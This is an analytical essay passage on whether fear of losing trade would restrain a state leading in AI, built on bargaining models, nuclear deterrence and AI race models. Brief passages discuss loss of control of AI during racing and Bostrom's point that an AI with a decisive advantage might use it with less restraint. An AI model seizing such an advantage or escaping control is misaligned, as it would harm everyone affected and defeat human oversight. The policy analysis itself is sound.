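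Davidson thinks AI could shorten that long run considerably, because fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks, while people would take years or decades. His best guess for the elasticity in AI research is between about 0.83 and 1. If the same range applied to imports, the loss in the table would rise from 7% to at most 10% when A grew tenfold, and trade losses would stay roughly in proportion to output. They would shrink as a percentage of output only if the elasticity were above 1.

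He also distrusts the lower estimates because they come from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, and nobody has tested the formula when one input grows a thousandfold. The same objection applies to the example with imports, where A grows ten or a hundred times. The table illustrates the argument, but its larger figures are not forecasts.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve all kinds of work together, but real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. A break in trade would give the AI leader a strong reason to research how to make the parts it could no longer buy, and AI would give it far more researchers for that work.

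More researchers may not help much if the slow step is physical. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether better thinking could make up for fewer experiments in AI research. Sceptics argue that ideas eventually need testing, which takes a lot of computing power. Their case is stronger for chip-making machines. The leader would have to build prototypes, find out why they failed and set up factories for thousands of precise parts, and it might need some of the machines it lacked to make the chips that ran its AI.

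The two sides also disagree about when the essential tasks will stop being scarce. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which discusses Jones's work, predicts that the changes will take a few decades and notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that robots will outperform people by about 2030 at whatever tasks growth requires, and that the elasticity of substitution between human and machine work will then no longer matter. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) shows that growth can explode within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if automation spreads fast enough.

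Replacing human workers would not end a country's dependence on imports, however. Bayesian Investor expects bottlenecks to remain after 2030, probably including energy, and a leader might have to import energy or the equipment to produce it. But such limits are easy to overstate. Erdil and Besiroglu list land, energy and capital as possible constraints on an AI economy, and complain that people who cite these constraints rarely work out how much growth they would still allow.

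The harm a leader would suffer from using coercion depends on how long it takes to replace what it loses in the rupture. If AI found substitutes within weeks, the loss would end before it did much harm. If they took two years while home production doubled every year, A would rise from 10 to 40, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the loss from halved imports would grow from 34% to 45%. Faster research helps the leader only if it shortens the wait by more than AI speeds up everything else. Suppose AI cut the time needed to replace a machine from ten years to two, but also cut the economy's doubling time from thirty years to one. Measured in doublings of the economy, the wait would grow from one-third to two.

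## The case that exploiting a lead adds little to holding it peacefully

Trade losses don't have to be large to restrain a leader that has little to gain from coercion or breaking agreements. A leader that never threatened anyone would still get most of what AI offers a country, such as cheaper goods, better medicine and faster science. On this view, people who expect the gains from exploiting a lead to far exceed the trade losses are wrongly counting benefits the leader would get anyway.

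### Why a larger share might be worth little

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this argument in a 2018 talk and a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only at the other's expense, and then lets the stock grow.

Suppose two parties each start with half of their combined wealth. If the total grows by 50%, an even split gives each of them 1.5 times what it had. If one party takes 90% of the new total, it gets 2.7 times what it had and the other loses 70% of its holdings, so both have a strong reason to fight over the split. If the total grows a thousandfold instead, an even split gives each party 1,000 times what it had. A party that takes 90% gets 1,800 times what it had, but even the other party ends up with 200 times what it started with.

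Drexler measures value by the logarithm of resources. On that scale, if total resources grow by half, a party that takes 90% of them gains about 2.5 times as much as it would from an even split, but if they grow a thousandfold, it gains only 9% more. A party should therefore care far more about getting a reasonable share of the growth than about getting most of it. Drexler also warns that "greed brings risk". Trying to take nearly everything provokes resistance, so it can leave a party worse off on average even though success would leave it slightly better off.

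On a logarithmic scale, raising a party's share from 50% to 90% is worth the same whatever the total. Growth matters because it gives the party much more to lose. Drexler goes further in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* and suggests that people would care less about doubling an enormous windfall than about doubling what they have now.

That seems plausible, but he notes that it depends on the government facing, in effect, a single decision about a huge change. If output grew by half every few months and the government decided afresh each time, every decision might look like one with plenty to fight over. The government also has to understand in advance how much growth is coming. In 2018 Drexler thought that serious policy discussion still excluded the possibility of such growth.

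### How much risk a leader should accept

Suppose world output rises from 1 today to 100, and a peaceful leader would hold 60 of it. If the leader exploits its lead and succeeds, it gets all 100. If it fails, a devastating war leaves it with 0.025, about a tenth of what the United States produces now.

With logarithmic utility, success is worth an extra ln(100/60), or 0.51, while failure costs ln(60/0.025), or 7.78. If q is the chance of failure, the attempt is worthwhile only when

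(1 − q) × 0.51 > q × 7.78

which means that q must be below about 6%. If every unit of output counts equally, the leader stands to gain 40 and lose almost 60, and it should accept any chance of failure up to 40%. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of failure when one part of the example changes.

| Example | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 6% | 40% |
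| A peaceful leader would hold 90 | 1.3% | 10% |
| A peaceful leader would hold 30 | 15% | 70% |
| World output stays at 1 and a peaceful leader holds 0.6 | 14% | 41% |
| Failure only halves the leader's output, to 30 | 42% | 57% |

Growth reduces the acceptable risk from 14% to 6% under logarithmic utility but hardly changes it under linear utility. So Drexler's conclusion depends on governments disliking ruin much more than they like extra wealth.

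The last row matters most for trade. A rupture is much milder than a nuclear war, and a leader that risked losing at most half its output might accept a 42% chance of failure. The example is therefore mainly an argument about catastrophe. But a leader could lose trade even if its attempt succeeded. If a permanent rupture cut its output by 40%, that would cancel the whole gain from 60 to 100. For a leader that would hold 90 peacefully, a permanent loss of 10% would be enough. The threat of losing trade should therefore work best on a leader that already has almost everything.

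In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives reasons other than risk aversion why a human group might not use a decisive advantage. The group may want only a limited amount, may follow decision rules other than getting as much as possible, may be unsure what its advantage would allow, or may fail to coordinate. A takeover also has drawbacks even when it succeeds. He thinks these reasons might restrain an AI with the same advantage much less.

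Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that ethics, domestic politics and international norms often keep states from using all the power they have, as they did during the American nuclear monopoly. These limits could weaken as AI advances. One worry in the online discussion of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay about AI and nuclear deterrence, is that rulers would take greater risks with their citizens' lives if their economies no longer needed human workers.

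### Security, status and control

Some goods do not become more plentiful as output grows. Only one country can be the strongest in the world, for example, no matter how much steel countries produce. Rendall and colleagues cite Jens Jørund Tyssedal's paper "The mirage of abundance" against Drexler's hope.

Drexler expects rivalry over status to matter less when everyone is rich. In his talk, he imagines billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft, so that everyone keeps their rank and nobody is poor. He has no such answer for people who want power over others, and concedes in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that this desire "remains problematic". For a ruler who cared only about complete control, 60% of world output would be worth no more than 0.025, and any chance of success would justify the attempt.

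Even a government with modest aims has to worry about security. Drexler argues that defensive technology could become good enough that one country's wealth would not threaten another, but he leaves demonstrating this to later work. Without such technology, the leading country may fear that a rival will overtake it and use the lead with less restraint.

The usual argument for racing also rests on fear. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) mostly want to stop an adversary from getting there first. They are not arguing for conquest. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would lose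 power or China would cease to be a great power.

The same example can include this fear. Suppose the peaceful leader sees a 10% chance that a rival will overtake it and reduce it to 0.025, and expects successful exploitation to remove that danger. With logarithmic utility, it should accept up to a 16% chance of failure instead of 6%. If it puts the danger at 20%, it should accept up to 25%. A government that dreads ruin therefore has reason to avoid the gamble but also reason not to leave a dangerous rival in place.

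Drexler's argument therefore explains much better why a secure leader would not exploit its lead out of greed than why a frightened one would not exploit it in self-defence, because more output does not reduce fear unless it also makes the leader safer.

### Whether conquest pays

A leader that wants more must also be able to get it. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied what invaders gained from industrial societies in the twentieth century. His cases include the German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr between the wars, the Japanese empire and the Soviet Union's dealings with Eastern Europe. He concludes that ruthless invaders can profit from such conquests by suppressing opposition and forcing the defeated society to collaborate.

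Danchev, in the review *Vassals can be good for you*, was not persuaded by the book and asked whether conquest was paying in places such as Bosnia and Chechnya. But neither was the kind of rich industrial economy Liberman mainly studied, so they are not a very good test of his claim.

Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, argued in 1999 that the world economy had changed since Liberman's cases. Multinational companies now spread the stages of making one product over many countries, so an invader may capture only some of the stages. A knowledge-based economy also needs open exchange and foreign investment, and an occupation would probably deter both.

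Advanced chips fit Brooks's argument well. Taiwan makes a large share of them, but its factories use Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software. An invader that captured the factories undamaged would still need supplies from those countries, and the invasion would put that trade at risk.

AI could strengthen either side of this debate. Liberman's conclusion depends on suppressing opposition, which better surveillance would make easier. Brooks's objection would be much weaker if AI let the conqueror make every missing part itself. But a country that could make everything itself would also have less reason to seize foreign factories.

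Liberman's invaders first had to win their wars. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AI would make winning easy. Opponents in war avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. His example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which depended on a brilliant deception. If the Allies had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. AI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

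Weisiger accepts that AI could make an army much faster, for instance by controlling swarms of drones. He expects its opponents to respond, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and even netting. The army would then keep losing its best equipment, and its success would depend on how quickly it could replace those losses. If an AI leader imports parts for its weapons, a break in trade could slow that replacement just as it went to war.

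Military victory also does not guarantee obedience. Weisiger notes that the United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. AI propaganda might not help much, because people who suspected that a message came from the occupier's AI could become more determined to resist. However, Weisiger expects the gap between armies that use AI well and those that do not to grow, so a country with an AI lead might win some wars against weak countries very easily.

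### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed rival can destroy the leading state's cities without first defeating its army. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end this danger. Even if AGI produced an excellent missile shield, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading state in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A nuclear-armed state without AGI could therefore still resist coercion over its most vital interests.

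Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said on 80,000 Hours that to escape nuclear retaliation, a country leading in AI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down any missiles that survived. Submarines are the hardest targets because radar is of little use under water, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The rival could also deploy decoys and jam sensors.

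Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Nobody can rehearse a complete disarming strike against a real opponent, so the side with the AI lead would have to trust that everything would work the first time.

Outgrowing a nuclear rival would not remove the problem either. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, a more extreme case than Russia, but they still have little ability to make it give up things it cares about.

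The opposing case is largely about cost. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. AI could reverse this by automating most of the engineering. In his example, interceptors fall to $100,000 each while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million.

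Pimpale expects cheap satellites to search for submarines with radar and lasers, and underwater drones to follow the submarines they find. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. The leader might never have to launch such a strike. If it could credibly threaten to win almost any war, it would have enormous leverage in every negotiation, and the gain from coercion would no longer be small.

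Pimpale's figures are optimistic, though. He forecasts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but his example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would only bring them down to the price of a missile, and even that could be hard. Research and overheads make up about half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so eliminating them completely would reduce costs by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the remaining production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale does think many of those costs could fall, since the physical parts of some expensive components cost very little.

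*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one North Korean missile, because it cannot know where the launch will happen. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost over $160 million. The same interceptors could guard against launches from many places, but a rival could overwhelm them by firing many missiles from one area. Pimpale would answer that the shield only has to stop the missiles that survive the first strike.

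The essay itself takes a middle position, that nuclear weapons give countries that are behind in AI more time. China could use that time to develop its own AI and protect its forces, so the United States probably couldn't disarm it. Russia has little AI of its own and might slowly become too weak to resist. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure. The leading country could also make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war to its rival, but nobody knows in advance which demand would finally provoke one.

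Much depends on whether AI improves faster than rivals can respond. Rivals could see a new network of satellites or ocean sensors being built, but Winter-Levy points out that they might not see improvements in the analysis of existing intelligence, and so could become vulnerable without knowing it. Even then, he expects politics and bureaucracy to delay the leader, since a president would have to stake the country's survival on an untested system.

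Fear of a disarming strike could do harm long before anyone could carry one out. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. Pimpale thinks rivals might put their forces on higher alert or attack the leader's chip supply chain. A leader could therefore face a greater risk of war without gaining any power to coerce.

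Nuclear deterrence gives much less protection to countries without nuclear weapons, unless a nuclear ally defends them. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons, and all three supply things an AI leader would need. The leader might find it easiest to threaten the countries whose trade it needs most.

### Adding the risk of losing control of AI

Exploiting a lead may also mean developing AI faster than is safe. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if AI capabilities improved extremely quickly. If they improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene. But people would also be most likely to lose control of the AI during very rapid improvement, so a leader can't assume that it would get the largest possible gains with only an ordinary level of risk.

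*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Even after a pause, one of them eventually wins. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. The researchers base the 15% on surveys of AI experts, who disagree widely.

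A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a safe contest gets 1 − w. The winner's advantage, w, ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. If uncontrolled AI causes a catastrophe, both states get −L. L can be greater than 1, since human extinction could be much worse than losing to a rival.

Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and s the chance that a winner which has raced keeps control, here 0.85. Racing also makes a state faster. The model measures this by B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause when

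L ≥ w(1 − P)(1 − e^−B)/(1 − s) − 1

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

L ≥ s × w(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

Both conditions are easier to meet when the winner's advantage is small or the state is already likely to win. The table gives the lowest L at which pausing is better, calculated from these formulas.

| State's position | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
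| Even contest, w = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Even contest, w = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Even contest, w = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, w = 1, σ = 0.1 | Always pauses | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance, w = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In an even contest with w = 1, both states race if L is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it does not. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect of each other.

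A clear leader, by contrast, has an 88% chance of a safe win if both sides pause. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 97%, but the 15% risk of catastrophe would reduce its chance of a safe win to 83%. So in this model the leader has no reason to break a moratorium that its rival is keeping. The rival is more likely to defect, because it would probably lose a safe contest. When L is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the rival races.

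This gives a leader a reason to promise that it will not exploit a win. If the rival could expect to trade freely and share in the benefits even after losing, w would be smaller and the rival would have less reason to race. Coercion would do the opposite by showing the rival how badly it might fare if it lost.

The model leaves out trade, but it is easy to add. Suppose a state in the even contest with w = 1 and σ = 0.1 would lose trade if it raced while its rival paused. Racing would raise its chance of a safe win from 50% to about 70% but create a 12% chance of catastrophe. If the state thought catastrophe no worse than defeat (L = 0), the lost trade would have to be worth about 20% of a safe win to deter it from racing. If L were 1, about 7% would be enough. Trade losses too small to deter a state by themselves could therefore deter one that also feared losing control of its AI.

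Governments act on what they believe L to be. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising, citing opinion polls, public letters from AI researchers and the creation of government safety institutes. But Rendall and colleagues say the current American administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also quote a warning that officials might revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", a view that would put L at zero or below in this model.

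The model covers only some of the ways to exploit a lead. Breaking a limit on AI development could increase the risk of losing control, but a leader that already had advanced AI could threaten a supplier without making its AI more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision by two states. They expect that more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

A different model of the race reaches the opposite conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff. If a first strike has a chance π of success, costs I to prepare and brings destruction D if it fails, it is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds

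(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 910 when it has a 10% chance. More destructive weapons make waiting more attractive, because a state that waits avoids the destruction. But in the AI race, a state that waits is still exposed to whatever its rival builds. In the model, waiting doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe, so even a terrible one gives neither state a reason to hold back.

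The two models differ on what a state achieves by pausing alone. In the even contest that Roussel and colleagues describe, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning safely, so pausing makes catastrophe somewhat less likely. If the rival is certain to win with equally dangerous AI, pausing alone achieves nothing. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement each side can verify, so that a state gives up its chance to race only if its rival does too.

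## The case that trade losses change the terms of a bargain

If the leader's threat works, the target gives way and trade continues, so the leader avoids the losses that might have restrained it. On this view, potential trade losses mostly determine how much each side concedes. If trade does break down, something else must explain it, because both sides would have done better with some deal that avoided the breakdown.

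### The range of possible deals

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose state A would beat state B with probability p, and the winner takes everything in dispute. Let cA and cB be what each side loses by fighting, whoever wins, as a share of what is in dispute. If neither state minds risk, A prefers a peaceful deal to war when the deal gives A a share above p − cA, and B prefers it when A's share is below p + cB. Because cA and cB are both positive, there are always deals that both states prefer to war, which Fearon calls the bargaining range.

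Trade losses are part of the cost of fighting. Suppose an AI leader and a rival dispute a territory worth 100. The leader would have a 70% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 10 plus the lost trade shown in the table.

| Trade lost in a war | Leader's value of fighting | Rival's value of fighting | Leader's share in deals both prefer to war | Middle of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
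| None | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 | 70 |
| Leader loses 5, rival loses 15 | 55 | 5 | 55 to 95 | 75 |
| Leader loses 15, rival loses 5 | 45 | 15 | 45 to 85 | 65 |

Trade widens the range in both cases, which should make a deal easier to find. It also shifts the middle of the range against the side with more trade to lose. Suppose the leader held half the territory at the start and the two sides always settle on the middle. If they don't trade, the leader gains 20 by threatening war. If they do trade and the leader depends on it more than the rival does, the leader still gains 15, so trade reduces the rival's loss by only 5.

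AI could make whatever is in dispute much more valuable. If the territory were worth 1,000, and war still cost the leader a total of 15 and the rival a total of 25, the leader would accept as little as 685 and the rival would concede as much as 725. The range of acceptable deals would shrink from 40% of the territory's value to 4%. It would never close, but a small misjudgement by either side could now end the talks. If the costs of war grew in proportion to the territory's value, the range would stay at 40%.

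Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side knows things about its strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side would later have an incentive to break it.

He also considers prizes that the two sides cannot divide, such as a throne. Control of a uniquely powerful AI system might be another. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that both sides would still do better to draw lots with the same odds as the war, because they would avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so this too is a commitment problem.

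### Why fear of losing trade invites harder demands

Trade makes a state less willing to fight over its demands, so it should make fewer of them. But trade also makes the target less willing to fight and more likely to concede, which makes a demand more tempting. Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, concludes that the net effect on the likelihood of conflict is indeterminate. A supplier that badly needs the AI leader's market may therefore attract threats that a less dependent country would not.

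Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, go further, arguing that the two effects generally cancel out. In their example, A and B dispute $100 and are equally likely to win a war. War would cost A $20 and B between nothing and $40, but only B knows its own cost. A offers $30, the least B would accept if its cost were average. B accepts if its cost is at least $20 and fights if it is lower, so the chance of war is one half.

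Now suppose that peace also brings each side $10 from trade. A cuts its offer to $20, because B will get the other $10 from trade. A's lower offer cancels out B's gain from trade, so B accepts in the same cases as before and war is just as likely.

However, this result depends on how A chooses its offer. Suppose A weighs what it would keep against the chance that B refuses. Without trade, A's best offer would be $40, and B would accept three times in four. If trade were worth $10 to each side, A would still offer $40, but B would always accept. If only B gained the $10, A would offer $35, and B would accept seven times in eight. Trade therefore makes war less likely in both cases. When only B fears losing trade, A offers less, but it doesn't take the whole benefit because it would lose by fighting too.

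Gartzke and colleagues allow one exception to their result. If war would cost B between $50 and $90, B would at best break even by fighting, so it would concede whatever A demanded. They think economic losses are seldom this large relative to the stakes of a major war, though such losses may occasionally prevent minor disputes. An AI leader might likewise drop a small demand to protect its trade, but not one that could decide its future position in the world.

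Trade also gives states a way to show their resolve without fighting. A government that says it would rather lose trade than give in is more believable if it actually cuts some. Gartzke and colleagues cite the Agadir crisis of 1911 as a financial example. France had sent troops to the Moroccan capital, and Germany wanted compensation. When negotiations broke down, French and British withdrawals from German banks led to a financial crisis, and Germany conceded that November. A partial break in trade with an AI leader could similarly be a bargaining move that both sides expect to reverse later.

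### How much a state concedes, and how often talks succeed

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) combines this kind of bargaining with a detailed model of world trade. It measures a country's opportunity cost of war as the log of its consumption in peace minus the log of its consumption in war, which for small losses is close to the percentage of consumption lost. In the model, each government also has private information about how bad the war would be for it.

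To settle a dispute, both governments announce how much they would lose from a war. If the announced losses add up to more than zero, there is peace, and the government that announced the larger loss concedes half the difference. Otherwise, the talks fail and war follows. Each government is tempted to understate its loss to get better terms, but if both understate their losses too much, they miss a deal that would have suited them both.

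Let a be the leader's opportunity cost of war, b the rival's, and η (eta) the amount of private information. On average, when talks succeed, the rival concedes

(b − a)/2

and the chance that talks succeed is

(a + b)²/η²

up to a maximum of 1. The concession depends on the difference between the two costs, while the chance of a settlement depends on their sum.

If war would cost each side 14% and η is 30%, neither side concedes anything on average, and talks succeed 87% of the time. If the rival then comes to depend on the leader's AI services, so that war would cost it 16%, it concedes 1% of consumption and talks always succeed. A leader that also makes itself less dependent on the rival gets better terms but raises the risk of war. If it reduces its own cost of war to 12% by importing less from the rival, the concession doubles to 2%, but the chance that talks succeed falls back to 87%.

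Mayer and colleagues applied the model to the United States and China, using trade data from 1995 to 2020. They calculate that in the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace. These concessions shrank as Americans came to depend more on Chinese goods, and disappeared by 2015. The researchers inferred these figures from trade patterns without observing any concessions, so the figures show how much trade could shift bargaining power, not what China gave up in any particular dispute.

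They also estimate that the best American tariff on Chinese goods would be 13% if the United States ignored the risk of conflict, because a tariff would improve the terms on which Americans trade. The best tariff falls to 8% once they include its effect on bargaining and war. A 25% increase in the cost of importing from China would lower the chance of settling a dispute by about three percentage points.

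Because nobody knows the true value of η, the 8% figure assumes that a settlement was certain in 2018. If the chance of a settlement had been below 60%, the best tariff would have been at least 13%, because reducing the damage from a likely war would matter more than preventing it. AI could raise η. Oscar Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can reveal the size of a rival's data centres but not the algorithms running in them. In the example above, with costs of 14% and 16%, raising η from 30% to 35% would cut the chance of a settlement from 100% to 73%.

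Lost trade is a fairly small part of the cost of war in these estimates. The American cost peaked at 14.4% in 2014, and lost trade accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of that. Most of the rest is war damage, which Mayer and colleagues set at 13% of output to represent a conventional war. A nuclear war would do far more damage, so lost trade would be an even smaller share of the cost.

### What a larger prize changes

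An appendix to *The Fragmentation Paradox* adds a prize to the model and finds that a more valuable prize doesn't make war more likely. In this version, each country starts with part of the prize, the winner of a war takes all of it, and both sides know the odds.

Suppose each side holds half of a prize worth 2% of consumption, and the leader would win a war 80% of the time. Before costs, the leader can expect to gain 0.6% of consumption from war, and the rival can expect to lose the same amount. This makes war less costly for the leader and more costly for the rival by the same amount, so their combined cost and the chance of a settlement don't change. But the rival now concedes an extra 0.6% to keep the peace. If the prize were worth 20%, the rival would concede an extra 6%, and war would be no more likely.

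In this model, the leader usually gets what it wants by making threats, and it loses trade only when talks fail. With a larger AI lead, it would demand more while trade continued as before. Because peace can include a great deal of successful coercion, continued trade is poor evidence that trade has restrained the leader.

The result holds only if all of the leader's gains from war would come at the rival's expense. In another extension, one country's ruler enjoys war for its own sake, which lowers the combined cost of war and makes talks more likely to fail. If the combined cost and η are both 30%, a private benefit worth 3% reduces the chance of a settlement to 81%. A country leading in AI might be in a similar position if it expected victory to speed up its own AI development and its rival would not lose an equal amount.

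The model also treats the dispute as a single bargain between countries of known strength, but with AI, the leader's strength may be growing while they negotiate.

### Promises made before a shift in power

Suppose a rival accepts a fair deal today and the leader becomes much stronger next year. The leader can then demand new terms, and both sides know this in advance. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

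Powell works out how large the shift must be. Let Δ (delta) be the increase in the leader's chance of winning, and d the share of the benefits that war would destroy. If both sides are patient, the rival prefers to fight at once when

Δ(1 − d) > d

For example, suppose the leader's chance of winning a war will rise from 50% to 80%, and war would destroy 20% of what the two sides have to divide. If the rival fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. If it waits, the leader will be able to insist on 80% of that 80%, or 64%, which leaves the rival at most 36%, so the rival does better to fight now. If lost trade raised the destruction to 30%, the rival could expect 35% from fighting now and up to 44% from waiting, so it would wait.

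| Share of benefits that war destroys | Shift in the chance of winning needed for a preventive war |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 30% | 43 percentage points |
| 40% | 67 percentage points |
| 50% or more | No shift is large enough |

Trade losses therefore help protect a rising leader from attack, but trade between two countries may not add much protection. If war destroyed the share of consumption that Mayer and colleagues estimate for the United States in 2014, a shift of about 15.5 percentage points would be enough to prompt an attack, compared with about 14 without the trade losses.

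The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a sudden gain of 30 percentage points leads to war, but six gains of 5 points do not if the two sides can renegotiate after each one. The rival gives up a little more each time, and fighting is never the better choice. A leader whose AI improved steadily could end up with almost everything it wanted without a war or a break in trade.

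The rival would not need to fight if the leader could promise to keep dividing the benefits equally. But if the leader's chance of winning rose to 80%, it would keep that promise only if breaking it led to losses of more than 37.5%. With smaller losses, it could expect to get more than half by fighting, so it could credibly threaten to fight for a larger share. At a 95% chance of winning, the losses would have to exceed 47%. Patell and Guest's power shift problem therefore arises here too, unless the trade losses grow with the leader's power.

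The losses must also last. Powell assumes that war destroys part of the benefits in every later period, which a temporary break in trade would not do. A leader that expected to replace its lost imports quickly would struggle to convince others that fear of losing them would make it keep its agreements.

The government may not bear these losses in full, either. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power decides whether to fight, and winning a war helps it stay in power. Suppose the faction has a 50% chance of keeping power after a settlement and an 80% chance after a victory. Suppose also that its country has an 80% chance of winning, and that whoever rules must give 20% of the country's resources to opponents at home. The faction would then prefer war to any deal the other country would accept, unless war destroyed more than about 22% of the resources. A government that cared only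 about the country's total resources would always prefer some deal to war.

### Superintelligence and the threat of preventive war

Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. He thinks a country that develops it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, and so escape any penalty for breaking its promises. Its rivals might therefore go to war to stop it from gaining that advantage.

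One commenter on Delaney's post, who had spent some time studying the question, put the chance of such an advantage below 10% because a rival's nuclear forces would be hard to overcome. He also expected governments to doubt that such an advantage was possible, and so to see little reason for a preventive war.

These estimates differ enough to change the result of Powell's formula. Suppose the leader has an even chance of winning a war now, and a decisive advantage would make victory certain. A 50% chance of gaining that advantage raises the leader's expected chance of winning by 25 percentage points, while a 10% chance raises it by 5. If war would destroy 15% of the benefits, the rival attacks when it expects a shift of more than about 18 points, so it would attack on Delaney's estimate but not on the reader's. If war would destroy more than a third of the benefits, the rival would not attack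 even if it were certain that the leader would gain the advantage. The prospect of nuclear retaliation could easily raise the expected damage that far, but lost trade alone probably could not.

Another reader expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses growing slowly and barely noticed. Other governments would then see it as more like the spread of computers through their armed forces than the arrival of nuclear weapons. That would make a preventive war less likely, but the rival might still have to make a long series of concessions.

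Delaney does not think rivals would object to superintelligence in itself. If the leading country could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone, they would much prefer that to risking nuclear war. He suggests research on lie detectors good enough to test whether national leaders mean to keep their treaties, and on AI systems that would refuse to help their own country disempower others. Unlike a trade penalty, an AI system's refusal would not depend on other countries remaining strong enough to punish the leading country. But those countries would need some way to check that it had not changed the system or secretly built another.

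### Using trade as the weapon

A leader can also use trade to coerce. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) studies how powerful countries influence others by threatening to suspend trade or finance. Specialisation and large-scale production make trade with such a country valuable and other suppliers poor substitutes for it. Partners that gain more from the relationship therefore have more to lose if it ends. If a partner complies, the leader gets what it demanded and keeps the trade.

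Gartzke and colleagues also describe the United States doing something similar to Britain during the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France had attacked Egypt over American objections. On 5 November the American government began selling pounds and told Britain it would keep selling them, and block British access to International Monetary Fund reserves, unless British forces withdrew. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day. The threat worked because Britain depended on American financial support far more than the United States depended on Britain's.

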